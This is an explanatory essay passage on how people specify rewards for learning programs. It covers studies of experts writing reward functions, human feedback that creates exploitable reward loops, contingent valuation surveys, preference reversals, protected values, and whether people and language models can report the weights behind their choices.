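The objections to asking people for their rewards were at first untested. Researchers have since watched people do two closely related tasks: writing a reward function for a program and scoring a program's actions while it learns. The researchers told participants the goal, so the experiments show how well people can turn a known goal into rewards. That ought to be easier than having to work out what they want as well.

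### Experts writing reward functions

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to write a reward function for a small game. A creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for it to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Eating stops its hunger for one step, but only when it is not thirsty, and on every step thirst has a 10 per cent chance of returning. Participants chose a reward for each of four states: both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train the creature several times, watch it, and see a graph of its true score.

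A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of the participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the learning.

Booth and colleagues worked out the best policy under each submitted reward function and compared it with the goal. Of the 30 functions, 25 produced the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

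One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The participant assigned rewards of 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking sounds sensible.

By rough arithmetic, the creature can earn more by staying at the water than by going back and forth to eat. On the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, food and water can be nine steps apart. The creature eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty again, which earns 10. It then walks nine steps to the water, hungry and thirsty, for −9, and nine steps back, only hungry, for 2.7. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way back. A creature that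 stays at the water and is thirsty one step in ten averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

Like this participant, 83 per cent of the group described judging how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty functions. Another participant recognised the problem, warning that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the creature at the water, but still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for exactly that state. The function worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

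Trial and error did not reliably expose such mistakes. Participants tried about four functions each, and the food and water moved at random whenever they trained a new creature, so someone could easily see only the easier layouts. Trial and error also fitted the rewards to the algorithm, so a function that someone keeps because it works may reflect the algorithm as much as the goal. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 had rejected a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computation, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple algorithm learned from them. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.07.

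Researchers design rewards for self-driving cars in the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them. In all eight publications whose reward designers explained their process, they had written a weighted sum of desirable and undesirable features and adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers examined most closely fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending the task. Without those details, a reader cannot tell which behaviour the rewards favour.

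### Scoring a dog's steps

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) recruited people online to train virtual dogs. A dog had to follow a path to a house on a three-by-three grid and stay out of the garden. In the first experiment, 39 participants each scored all 24 possible moves, with a different dog making each move. The scale ran from −1 (an uncomfortable shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at 0.5.

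Ho and colleagues looked for positive loops, routes that bring the dog back to where it started with a net gain. They found at least one in the scores of 36 of the 39 participants. They had also asked participants whether a dog would prefer, say, two scoldings and three praises to nothing, and they counted a loop through the garden only if the participant's answers implied that the dog would find it attractive. The scores on the longest loop, up the path and back through the garden, summed to +1.20 on average. The result hardly changed when 80 other participants used a scale with only physical feedback or only verbal feedback.

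In the first experiment, 15 participants (about two fifths) scored whether a move was correct. Another 16 scored the type of square instead, and rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house.

### Why praise for progress can pay better than finishing

Suppose a trainer gives a treat for every step towards the house, including the last step inside, and scolds the dog for every step back. The discount factor is 0.9, and the dog is one step from the door. Going in earns 1 and ends the walk. Stepping back and then forward again earns −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, and the dog can repeat this every two steps. The total is

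0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.81² × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1

A dog that maximises its rewards will never go in. The trainer means each treat as a sign that the dog is heading the right way, but the dog can step back and earn a treat for the same progress again and again, because a scolding takes away only half of what a treat gives. If the scolding were worth −1, each round trip would come to −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 and the dog would stop looping. A time limit would not prevent the looping. A dog with two steps to spare would make one round trip and then go in, for −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21 instead of 1.

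Trainers might notice such a loop and remove it. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 participants train a dog programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it got. After two perfect days, the dog walked the long loop, and participants' scores for the loop still averaged +0.67. In a follow-up with 41 participants and seven perfect days, the average fell to +0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. Participants still rewarded the correct steps along the path.

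They then ran three studies, each with 180 participants, in which the virtual dog or child learned from the feedback. Some learners maximised their total reward, while others treated each score as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct. Participants could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently finished the task. The reward-maximising learners kept going round to collect praise. Participants saw this and had been told that their bonus depended on how the learner performed on its own, yet they did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps more for these learners than for the others.

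A simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished wrong moves eventually taught every type of learner, including the reward-maximising one. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to communicate and expect the learner to work out what they mean.

### Short-sighted learners

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied the same loops as an engineering problem. They called the loops "positive circuits" and traced them to people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback. They also noticed that earlier researchers had discounted future rewards unusually steeply when the rewards came from people. Programmers who write the rewards themselves rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal used 0.75 to train a program in a simulated kitchen, and Knox and Stone used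 0 in their own system, TAMER.

With a factor of 0.75, the dog at the door would get only about 0.57 from endless round trips, so it would go in. But if the trainer ignored steps back instead of scolding the dog for them, round trips would be worth about 1.7 and the dog would stay outside.

With a discount factor of 0, the program considers only the next score, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect more. It treats the scores as judgments of Q and picks the action with the highest one, which is right if people score an action by its total future reward. But the program cannot plan towards a goal, so the trainer's scores have to favor the right action in every state.

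Knox and Stone found another remedy, letting the task continue after the goal. Suppose the dog starts again at the beginning of the path after entering the house. If every step forward earns a treat, walking the path over and over is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, far more than the 2.1 from going back and forth at the door. In several user studies, programs that looked far ahead learned successfully in continuing tasks of this kind. But the positive bias caused trouble again when a program updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones.

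### Praise that depends on the learner

People's scores also change as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that the score a person gives depends on the learner's current behavior. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), people in their test gave feedback while watching policies that the researchers had chosen in advance as good, average or bad. A trainer who has seen worse may praise a mediocre action, then criticize it once the learner can do better.

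Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats a score as an action's advantage over the learner's current policy instead of over the best policy. Suppose the child on the road, with the park closed, normally stands there for ever. His current policy is worth −10 and going home is worth 0.8, so going home deserves a score of 10.8. Once he goes home every day, it deserves 0, and dawdling for one step deserves −1.08. The score for going home changes even though the road and home do not, so a learner that recorded 10.8 as a fixed reward would be recording how much worse the child's old policy was than going home. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours.

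*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) states the underlying assumption more strongly, treating human feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. The dog experiments support this only in part. Rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, but they still averaged about 0.4 after seven perfect days, even though the advantage of an action the dog always takes is 0. People seem to keep rewarding a behavior for a while after they have come to expect it.

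### Telling the causes apart

Someone may reward progress because they confuse reward with value, because they want to teach, or because they fail to foresee what a program will do with their numbers. Each cause needs a different remedy. If the person confuses reward with value, a learner could treat their answers as values. If they want to teach, it could treat their answers as hints about the right action. If they fail to foresee what the program will do, they need help working out the consequences.

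If the cause is that people confuse reward with value, their scores for a state should change when its consequences change, even with nobody to teach. A direct test would ask people how much the child likes the road itself, with the park open and then closed. The existing experiments provide only suggestive evidence. In one of the dog studies, participants gave larger rewards for steps closer to the house, as they would if they were reporting values, but the follow-up found no clear trend. The participant whose creature drank for ever had scored "only hungry" above "only thirsty", although only the second state meets the goal. These scores are consistent with values, because being free of thirst lets the creature eat, but also with deliberately rewarding drinking as a useful step.

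If people score actions in order to teach, their scores should depend on the learner. Scores did change when MacGlashan and colleagues varied how good the learner's policy was and when Ho and colleagues let the learner improve, so teaching explains at least part of how people score actions live. A stricter test would compare one group training a learner with another group that had no learner present and only reported how good each step was. The wording of the request alone may matter a good deal. According to *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), children and adults give different information when asked to teach than when asked simply to convey something.

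To test for poor forecasting, researchers could ask people to predict what a program will do with their rewards, show them what it does, and let them revise. Someone who foresees a loop and leaves it in place has some other reason for it. The best evidence that forecasting matters comes from the hungry creature, where 25 of the 30 reward functions succeeded at first but only 14 did when the food and water were further apart. The goal and the learner were the same, but the designer had to think further ahead. The dog studies suggest that poor forecasting isn't the whole explanation, because participants watched the learner exploit their praise and kept giving it, although they may have thought the dog was just slow to learn.

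### Checking a draft

A program can do some of the forecasting for the person. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani et al., 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of some routes with a program's ranking of them by total reward. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, it is the number of pairs of routes ranked in the same order, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

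Suppose the child on the road would most like to go straight home, then to dawdle for one step before going home, and least like to stay on the road forever. If he rates the road 2 and home 5, these routes total 6.5, 7.85 and 20 respectively. All three pairs are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is −1, and the mistake can be found without training a program. With his true rewards, all three pairs are in the right order and the coefficient is 1.

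Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that this kind of check was uncommon. For their latest reward function, 22 had used trial and error and 18 had judged it by watching the trained program, but only 2 had scored example routes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) moves from tuning written rewards to learning rewards using the coefficient.

The coefficient covers only the routes that the person ranks, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that it may mislead if the stated ranking does not match what the person thinks. A designer who ranked routes only with food and water in neighbouring corners could get a perfect score and still have a reward function that fails when they are in opposite corners. Choosing the test cases is therefore a problem too. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has a program propose them, and with simulated designers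 this worked better than picking cases at random or by apparent difficulty. One revealing case was a road with only two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed.

A written reward will always miss some cases. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that a program should treat the reward as evidence about what its designer wants, gathered in the environments the designer had in mind. The program considers which true goals would have made that reward a sensible choice there. In a new environment, where those goals may call for different actions, it avoids the risky options. Given the function that assigns 0.5 for being only hungry, such a program would rely on it in the layouts its author had tried and be cautious about using it elsewhere.

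Language models can now write the first draft of a reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites systems such as RF-Agent, which uses a language model to search through a tree of possible reward functions, and REvolve, which improves candidate functions with human feedback. With this help, a person could describe the creature's goal as eating as much as possible and let the model choose the four numbers.

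Someone still has to reject a draft reward that keeps the creature at the water. In that game a program could do it, because the number of steps without hunger measures success exactly. Booth and colleagues point out that for many tasks such a measure is itself hard to specify. A person then has to judge the drafts. If they read the code, they may approve a reward for drinking, since drinking is a sensible thing to encourage. They are more likely to object if they see the creature spend all 200 steps at the water.

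## Why preferences without a price are hard to put into numbers

The people who wrote rewards for the hungry creature knew what counted as success, and a program could measure it. Someone who wants help choosing a job or a home cares about comfort, safety, dignity and the company of friends, and has no such way to measure them. Even a respondent who never confused reward with value would have to find a number for each.

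### What money supplies

Money makes it much easier to put a number on a preference. It is a common unit, so a person can compare strawberries with a haircut, and it has an obvious zero, which is neither paying nor receiving anything. People also get constant practice at trading it and notice when they have paid too much.

Economists have tried to extend this to things that nobody sells by asking people in surveys what they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. It seems to work best for goods that people are used to buying. In his 2010 foreword to *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), Kevin Boyle describes two early tests that compared survey answers with real sales. For strawberries, researchers found no significant difference. For permits to hunt deer, which hunters understand well but do not usually buy in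 a market, the survey answers were off by 25, 33 and 0 per cent in three experiments.

A reward function has to specify how much an agent likes each thing, not just which things it prefers. Suppose the park is closed and a friend keeps the child company on the road. If the company adds less than 1.2 to the reward of each step, the child's best policy is still to go straight home. If it adds more than 1.2, he does better to stay on the road forever. At 1.1, he likes the company more than he dislikes the road, but should still go home. A learner therefore needs a number for how much he likes the company, on the same scale as his dislike of the road and his wish to be at home. The model also adds up the rewards, so apart from discounting, the hundredth step with the friend has to be as good as the first. The number is hard to give because few people have ever thought about a friendship in this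 way.

### Three procedures and one painful knee

If a person's knee hurts every day, the simplest measure of how bad the pain is for them would be their *willingness to pay*, the most they would give for a treatment that removes it. If they say they would pay $200 a month for the treatment and $50 for a visit from a friend, a month without pain counts for as much as four visits.

A person who would pay $200 to have a sore knee treated might offer $400 after a large pay rise, although the knee hurts no less. The price also covers everything the treatment leads to. If the person would pay mainly because a sound knee would let them keep their job, the $200 is closer to a value than to a reward. A program that recorded it as a reward and then added the future wages would count the wages twice.

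Health researchers often avoid money and use a scale on which death is 0 and full health is 1. In a *standard gamble*, the respondent compares ten years with the painful knee with a gamble that gives ten healthy years with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The researcher varies p until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at p = 0.95, life with the knee scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. (Regan and Boutilier point out that a question about a single reward can take this form too.)

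A *time trade-off* involves no probabilities. The respondent compares living ten years with the painful knee to living fewer years in full health. If nine healthy years seem just as good, life with the painful knee gets a score of 9/10 = 0.9.

These two procedures can disagree even when the respondent makes no mistakes. Suppose a year with the knee is worth 0.8 of a healthy year to someone with a discount factor of 0.95 per year. Ten healthy years are worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹ = 8.03, and ten years with the knee are worth 0.8 × 8.03 = 6.42. About seven and a half healthy years are also worth 6.42, so the time trade-off gives a score of 0.75. The score is below 0.8 because the person gives up the last years, which count least.

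Discounting does not affect the standard gamble in this way. A respondent who cares only about the average result would accept the gamble if p is at least 6.42 / 8.03 = 0.8. But most people are cautious when their life is at stake. If the respondent's satisfaction grows with the square root of the total, they will want p to be at least √0.8, or about 0.89.

The same person can therefore score the same painful knee at 0.89 in a standard gamble and 0.75 in a time trade-off. Health researchers have generally found that standard gambles give higher scores. A learner could correct for the difference, but it would first have to ask more questions of the same difficult kind to find out how the respondent feels about risk and delay.

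### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Attitudes to risk and delay cannot explain every disagreement between procedures. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One pair consisted of

- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
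- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The safe bet pays $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each. If both answers came from the same preference, people would also give the higher price to the bet they chose.

| Respondents | Price | Stakes | After choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | After choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
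|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students gave the long shot a higher price every time they had chosen the safe bet. This kind of reversal was far more common than the opposite kind, whereas the two would be equally common if people were just as likely to slip when choosing as when naming a price. The students also weren't indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of their preferences from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and their choices of the safe bet averaged 3.10 when they later priced the long shot higher and 3.06 when they did not.

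Lichtenstein interviewed one student at length about his answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that he chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with these answers. If he were willing to buy as well as sell at his final prices, someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that from him for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and with neither bet.

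In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report finding the pattern in Las Vegas as well as among students, including for bets that lose money on average. According to *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, economists began to pay attention when David Grether and Charles Plott wrote about it in 1979.

### Buying and selling

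People also ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. In the first experiment, the average selling price for a long shot was $3.56 above its average payoff, while in the second, the average buying price was 4 cents below. The two groups saw different bets, which may explain part of this difference. But other researchers have found similar gaps for ordinary objects. In well-known experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted roughly twice as much for it as others would pay.

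Some of the gap between what people would pay to keep something and what they would demand to give it up makes sense for things that matter a great deal. People can't pay more than they have, but they can demand any amount. Someone with $1,000 could offer at most $1,000 to keep their sight and might refuse a billion dollars to lose it.

The gap between buying and selling prices is harder to explain for a small object like a mug, because neither buyers nor sellers are short of money. This gap is a particular problem for a reward function, which gives owning a mug one number however the owner got it. To match both prices, the state would have to record whether the person already had the mug when asked for a price. That is possible, but it means asking about every object twice.

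### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The bets had prizes in dollars, but Desvousges and colleagues asked about something most people have never tried to price. In 1991 they recruited 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta and told them about migrating waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. One group read that covering the ponds with wire nets would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another read 20,000 and a third 200,000. The questionnaires were otherwise the same, and each person wrote down the most their household would pay for the covers.

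The averages in the three groups were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in each. The third group's average was a tenth higher than the first's, for a hundred times as many birds. Several statistical tests found no reliable difference between the groups.

These answers could not serve as rewards that add up over time. Suppose a program records a reward of $80 each time it saves 2,000 birds. After ten such occasions, its total will be $800, ignoring discounting. But people asked about saving 20,000 birds at once offered $78, so the program could collect about ten times as much reward by saving the same birds in small batches.

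In another survey, 1,607 people considered a plan to limit damage from oil spills in the United States. Respondents who could name any amount offered slightly more on average to deal with small spills than with all spills. The form of the question mattered even more. Only 3 per cent of those who could name their own figure offered $1,000 or more, but when the researchers asked others whether they would pay exactly $1,000, 34 per cent said yes.

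Exxon paid for this research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The company had an interest in the result, because it might owe less if surveys could not measure what such damage was worth to people who never visit Alaska. Boyle says that Exxon did not influence the questions or how the team studied them. The results had a lasting effect on the field. In 1993 a panel set up by NOAA, the American government's ocean agency, said that such surveys should have to pass a *scope test*, in which separate groups consider different amounts of the same thing.

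Many surveys do pass. Richard Carson, an economist who defends contingent valuation, concedes in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that researchers can get results like the one with the birds, but denies that they are typical. He counted more than 30 tests with separate groups, contrary to the claim that few existed beyond those of Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

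But a survey can pass a scope test even if the amounts people offer barely increase. If one group offered $80 for 2,000 birds and another $81 for 200,000, a large enough survey would detect the increase, but a reward based on those answers would value the other 198,000 birds at a dollar in total. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, therefore examine whether the amounts in 111 studies increase at all and whether they increase by enough. Results can also be mixed within one survey. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about four sizes of oil spill in Arctic Norway. In their main analysis, only the offers for the very large and small spills differed reliably from each other.

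### Making up an answer

One explanation for this is that people often have no preference until someone asks about it. Slovic came to argue that they construct one during the questioning, out of whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff similarly argued that people have settled opinions about familiar matters but otherwise have to work out what they want from a few basic values, and that how a researcher asks the question affects what they conclude.

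The bets support this explanation well, because Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals from how people would approach each task. They suggested that someone naming a price starts with the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards to allow for the bet's other features, while someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point.

Their second experiment tested this with 49 pairs of bets. More people priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prizes made no difference to how many chose it. Losses affected choices but had no comparable effect on prices. People chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the bigger loss, and 34 per cent of the time when the safe bet carried it. A learner can't fix this by asking for more prices, because the average price would still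 depend too much on the prizes.

Critics of contingent valuation draw a harsher conclusion. An OECD review quotes the economist Jerry Hausman as saying that respondents "invent their answers on the fly", and that having no number is better than having one from such a survey. (Desvousges and colleagues thank Hausman among the researchers who worked for Exxon.) Hausman would rather have experts set the values. That may be reasonable for a court settling a damages claim, but it doesn't help a learner find out what a particular person cares about. Fischhoff's view suggests helping respondents instead, for instance by showing them several ways to look at a question before they answer.

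### Good preferences, bad measurements

Other researchers think that people do have these preferences and that surveys measure them badly. Plott, whose work with Grether brought the reversals to economists' attention, later proposed that people discover their preferences through practice, provided they have something to gain and can see the results of their decisions. If so, a person's first answer to an unfamiliar question may be wrong even though a right answer exists.

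The strawberries fit this view, and so do some weaknesses of the bird survey. People filled in the questionnaire at a shopping mall in about ten minutes, with nothing at stake. They may also have understood it differently from the researchers. All three groups were offered the same wire covers, so anyone who saw $25 as a fair contribution to covering the ponds had no reason to offer more for a larger number of birds.

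Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their third experiment to answer objections of this kind. They worked with each of the 14 participants individually and let them play the bets for real money. Each participant made every choice and named every price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. To sell a bet, the participant named a price and a roulette wheel determined an offer. The participant sold the bet for the amount offered if it was at least as high as their price, so they could only lose by naming a price that differed from what the bet was worth to them. Reversals were less common than in the first experiment, but they still occurred more than half the time when a participant chose a safe bet.

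Plott could reply that this was still not much practice. Participants practiced the selling procedure up to 12 times, but they played none of the main bets until they had priced them all, and nobody exploited their inconsistencies. The student with the 550-point long shot might well change his prices after losing 150 points a few times.

But if he did, it would not show that he had discovered a preference, because he might only have learned to make his answers agree. We could test this by training some people through trading and others through choosing. If both groups then ranked new bets the same way, that would suggest the ranking had been there from the start. If each group's ranking depended on its training, that would favor Slovic's explanation. The question hardly arises for dignity or a friend's company, because no market gives people the practice Plott has in mind.

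### Refusing to trade

Some people decline to give a number. In the bird survey, 206 of the 1,205 respondents did not write down an amount. Another 95 wrote $0 and gave reasons that Desvousges and colleagues read as a protest, such as that their household should not have to pay or that they could not work out an amount. The researchers followed common practice and excluded both groups, a quarter of the sample, so the averages of $80, $78 and $88 describe only people who gave an amount without protest.

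Several of those reasons concern who ought to pay rather than whether birds have a price. But the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca found that many people do hold *protected values*, which people say they would not give up for any amount of anything else. Someone may hold such a value against destroying forests or selling organs. These people also tend to care little about quantity. If destroying a forest is wrong, destroying a large one may seem no worse than destroying a small one. This could partly explain why the number of birds made so little difference, even among people who did name an amount.

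Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, found that people often react with outrage when someone proposes such a trade, and may think less of anyone who even considers it. A respondent who refuses to put a price on a child's safety may therefore be protecting their self-respect or reputation as well as the child.

A reward function has no good way to represent a refusal to trade. Suppose a parent says that no benefit could make up for an accident on the way home, and the learner gives an accident a reward of minus infinity. If every route has even a tiny chance of an accident, every route has an expected reward of minus infinity, and the learner can't choose between them. With a very large finite penalty, such as −1,000,000, it can choose, but it will accept a one-in-a-million chance of an accident for any benefit worth more than 1, which is the kind of trade the parent refused. The refusal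 also conflicts with the continuity axiom, which requires some small enough risk of the worst outcome to be worth taking.

Defenders of measurement answer that people make these trades all the time. The same parent lets the child cross the road to visit a friend, so the risk must have a price. Tetlock's own research gives them some support, because people accept many forbidden trades once someone describes them differently, for instance as a painful choice between two lives instead of between a life and money. Slovic's followers could say that the new description created a new preference. The parent might insist that letting the child cross was a matter of judgment and never involved a price. A learner that only predicts what the parent will do can ignore this objection, but one that acts for the parent must learn which trades the parent would object to.

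### Options that no number can compare

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose someone could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and finds neither career better. The law firm then raises its offer by $100 a year. If the careers had been equally good, the raise would make law the better choice. Most people would still find neither better, so it seems the careers weren't equal to begin with.

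Numbers cannot represent this. If the two careers have the same total reward, any improvement to one must put it ahead. If the totals differ, one was ahead already. Whatever numbers the respondent gives, they will imply a preference the respondent does not have. Ruth Chang, also a philosopher, agrees that the three usual relations do not cover such cases, but thinks the options can still be compared and calls them "on a par". A learner faces much the same difficulty either way, because two numbers can only be equal or unequal.

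The person might instead just be unsure which career is better. If they could judge each career only to within $10,000 a year, an extra $100 wouldn't help them decide, even if one career were truly better for them. Both explanations predict the same answer when the person is asked, but they differ on what more information could do. If the person is unsure, a year in each career might show them which is better, whereas on Raz's view they could know everything about both and still find neither better. Slovic might add that choosing one career and living with it could create the missing preference.

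Raz also argued that for some things, refusing to compare is part of what it means to value them. Someone who would accept $50 to spend an evening with a friend, or $60 to spend it elsewhere, treats friendship as a service. If that is right, the $50 visit in the knee example would be a problem even if the amount were correct, because a person who could readily price the visit might not be the friend the other person took them for.

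More than one of these explanations can be true, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of questions. People are unlikely to see two bets for a few dollars as incomparable or sacred, so the reversals mainly support Slovic's explanation. The strawberry example supports Plott's, but only for things that people buy regularly. The refusals in the bird survey are harder to interpret, because a blank answer could come from someone who has a protected value, cannot compare the options, or is in a hurry.

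### Do people know what they act on?

Perhaps a learner could avoid asking for exact amounts by asking what matters most. If a state's reward is a weighted sum of its features, the respondent only has to say how much weight each feature gets, though this assumes people know the weights they act on.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people mostly do not know why they make the choices they do. In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their choices, they usually rely on general ideas about what makes people choose things.

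Other researchers studied the question with *policy capturing*, where a policy is a person's way of combining information. They had people judge many cases, used statistics to estimate the weights behind the judgments, and compared these with the weights people said they had used. The results were mixed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of this kind from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the features, when many people take shortcuts.

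Morris and colleagues allowed for shortcuts in their own experiments. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described in a table with nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers worked out which weights best explained each person's choices and compared them with the person's report. The correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, averaged 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in a repetition with new sets of homes. It averaged 0.57 in a third experiment, in which people chose between real films and then had to watch a trailer for one of their choices.

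About half of the renters seem to have based their decisions on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without these renters, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for the homes. The scientists' average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

People could have done this by remembering their choices and working out what those choices had in common. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to estimate the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the participants weren't paid for accuracy. So people probably know something about their own choices that an observer can't see. But some participants did no better than chance, and none of the personal characteristics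 the researchers measured, including how insightful people believed they were, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

This does not refute the stocking study, because shoppers did not think of the stockings' position as a reason, whereas the tables of homes listed every feature that could matter. The participants choosing homes also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. Farber (2026), a student thesis, is less favourable. It had 471 people choose between foods with nine features and then rank the features, and it reports that they had limited awareness of what drove their choices. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that estimating one person's weights properly takes a large number, such as 100. Part of the mismatch between the rankings and the estimated weights may therefore come from errors in the estimates.

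Researchers have also compared language models with the human figures. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, for example between condos for Macbeth. The researchers drew each character's weights at random and showed the models only examples of choices, never the weights themselves. When asked, the models reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those behind their own choices. After the models were trained on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

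Plunkett and colleagues compare this with about 0.80, which they give as the highest figure for people, although Morris and colleagues also report 0.86. The comparison is loose because the figure for people averages separate correlations for each person, while the figure for the models pools all the characters. Plunkett and colleagues had also picked the weights themselves, so they could help the models by showing them the right answers. A learner could not help a person this way, because if it already had the right answers it would not need to ask.

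### From weights to rewards

Even an accurate report of how someone chose may not describe their reward. Someone who chose homes by size alone can truthfully report a weight of 1 for size and 0 for everything else, but choosing by size was a shortcut that worked well enough for the homes on offer. A program that took these weights as their reward would pick a home next to a motorway over a quiet one that was a square foot smaller. Across the experiments, only about 40 per cent of participants weighed up all the features in the way that a weighted sum requires.

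Weights also depend on the range of options. Suppose the homes run from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, and a person gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2. Moving from the smallest home to the largest is worth 0.75, and moving from the worst kitchen to the best is worth 0.2. If the next set of homes runs only from 1,000 to 1,200 square feet, moving from the smallest to the largest is worth 0.075, so the kitchen matters more than size. Yet someone asked only how much they care about size may well give the same answer as before.

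Finally, a weight can mix reward with value. One renter may give traffic a large weight because she hates the noise, and another because she has to sleep before an early shift. Both can report the weight correctly, but only the second will care less about traffic once she finds a job that starts at noon.

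## Asking fewer and easier questions

The strongest argument for asking people for their rewards is that a learner rarely needs the whole reward function to find a good policy. Suppose the park is closed and the child's parents know that home has a reward of 2, but know only that the road's reward lies between −2 and 1. Staying on the road forever is worth ten times the road's reward, and going home is worth the road's reward plus 1.8. Going home is therefore best whenever the road's reward is at most 0.2, so the parents only need to know which side of 0.2 it falls on.

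In Regan and Boutilier's method, the learner keeps track of all the rewards consistent with the answers so far, chooses a safe policy for that set, and asks about whatever could make the policy a bad choice.

### A safe policy for an uncertain reward

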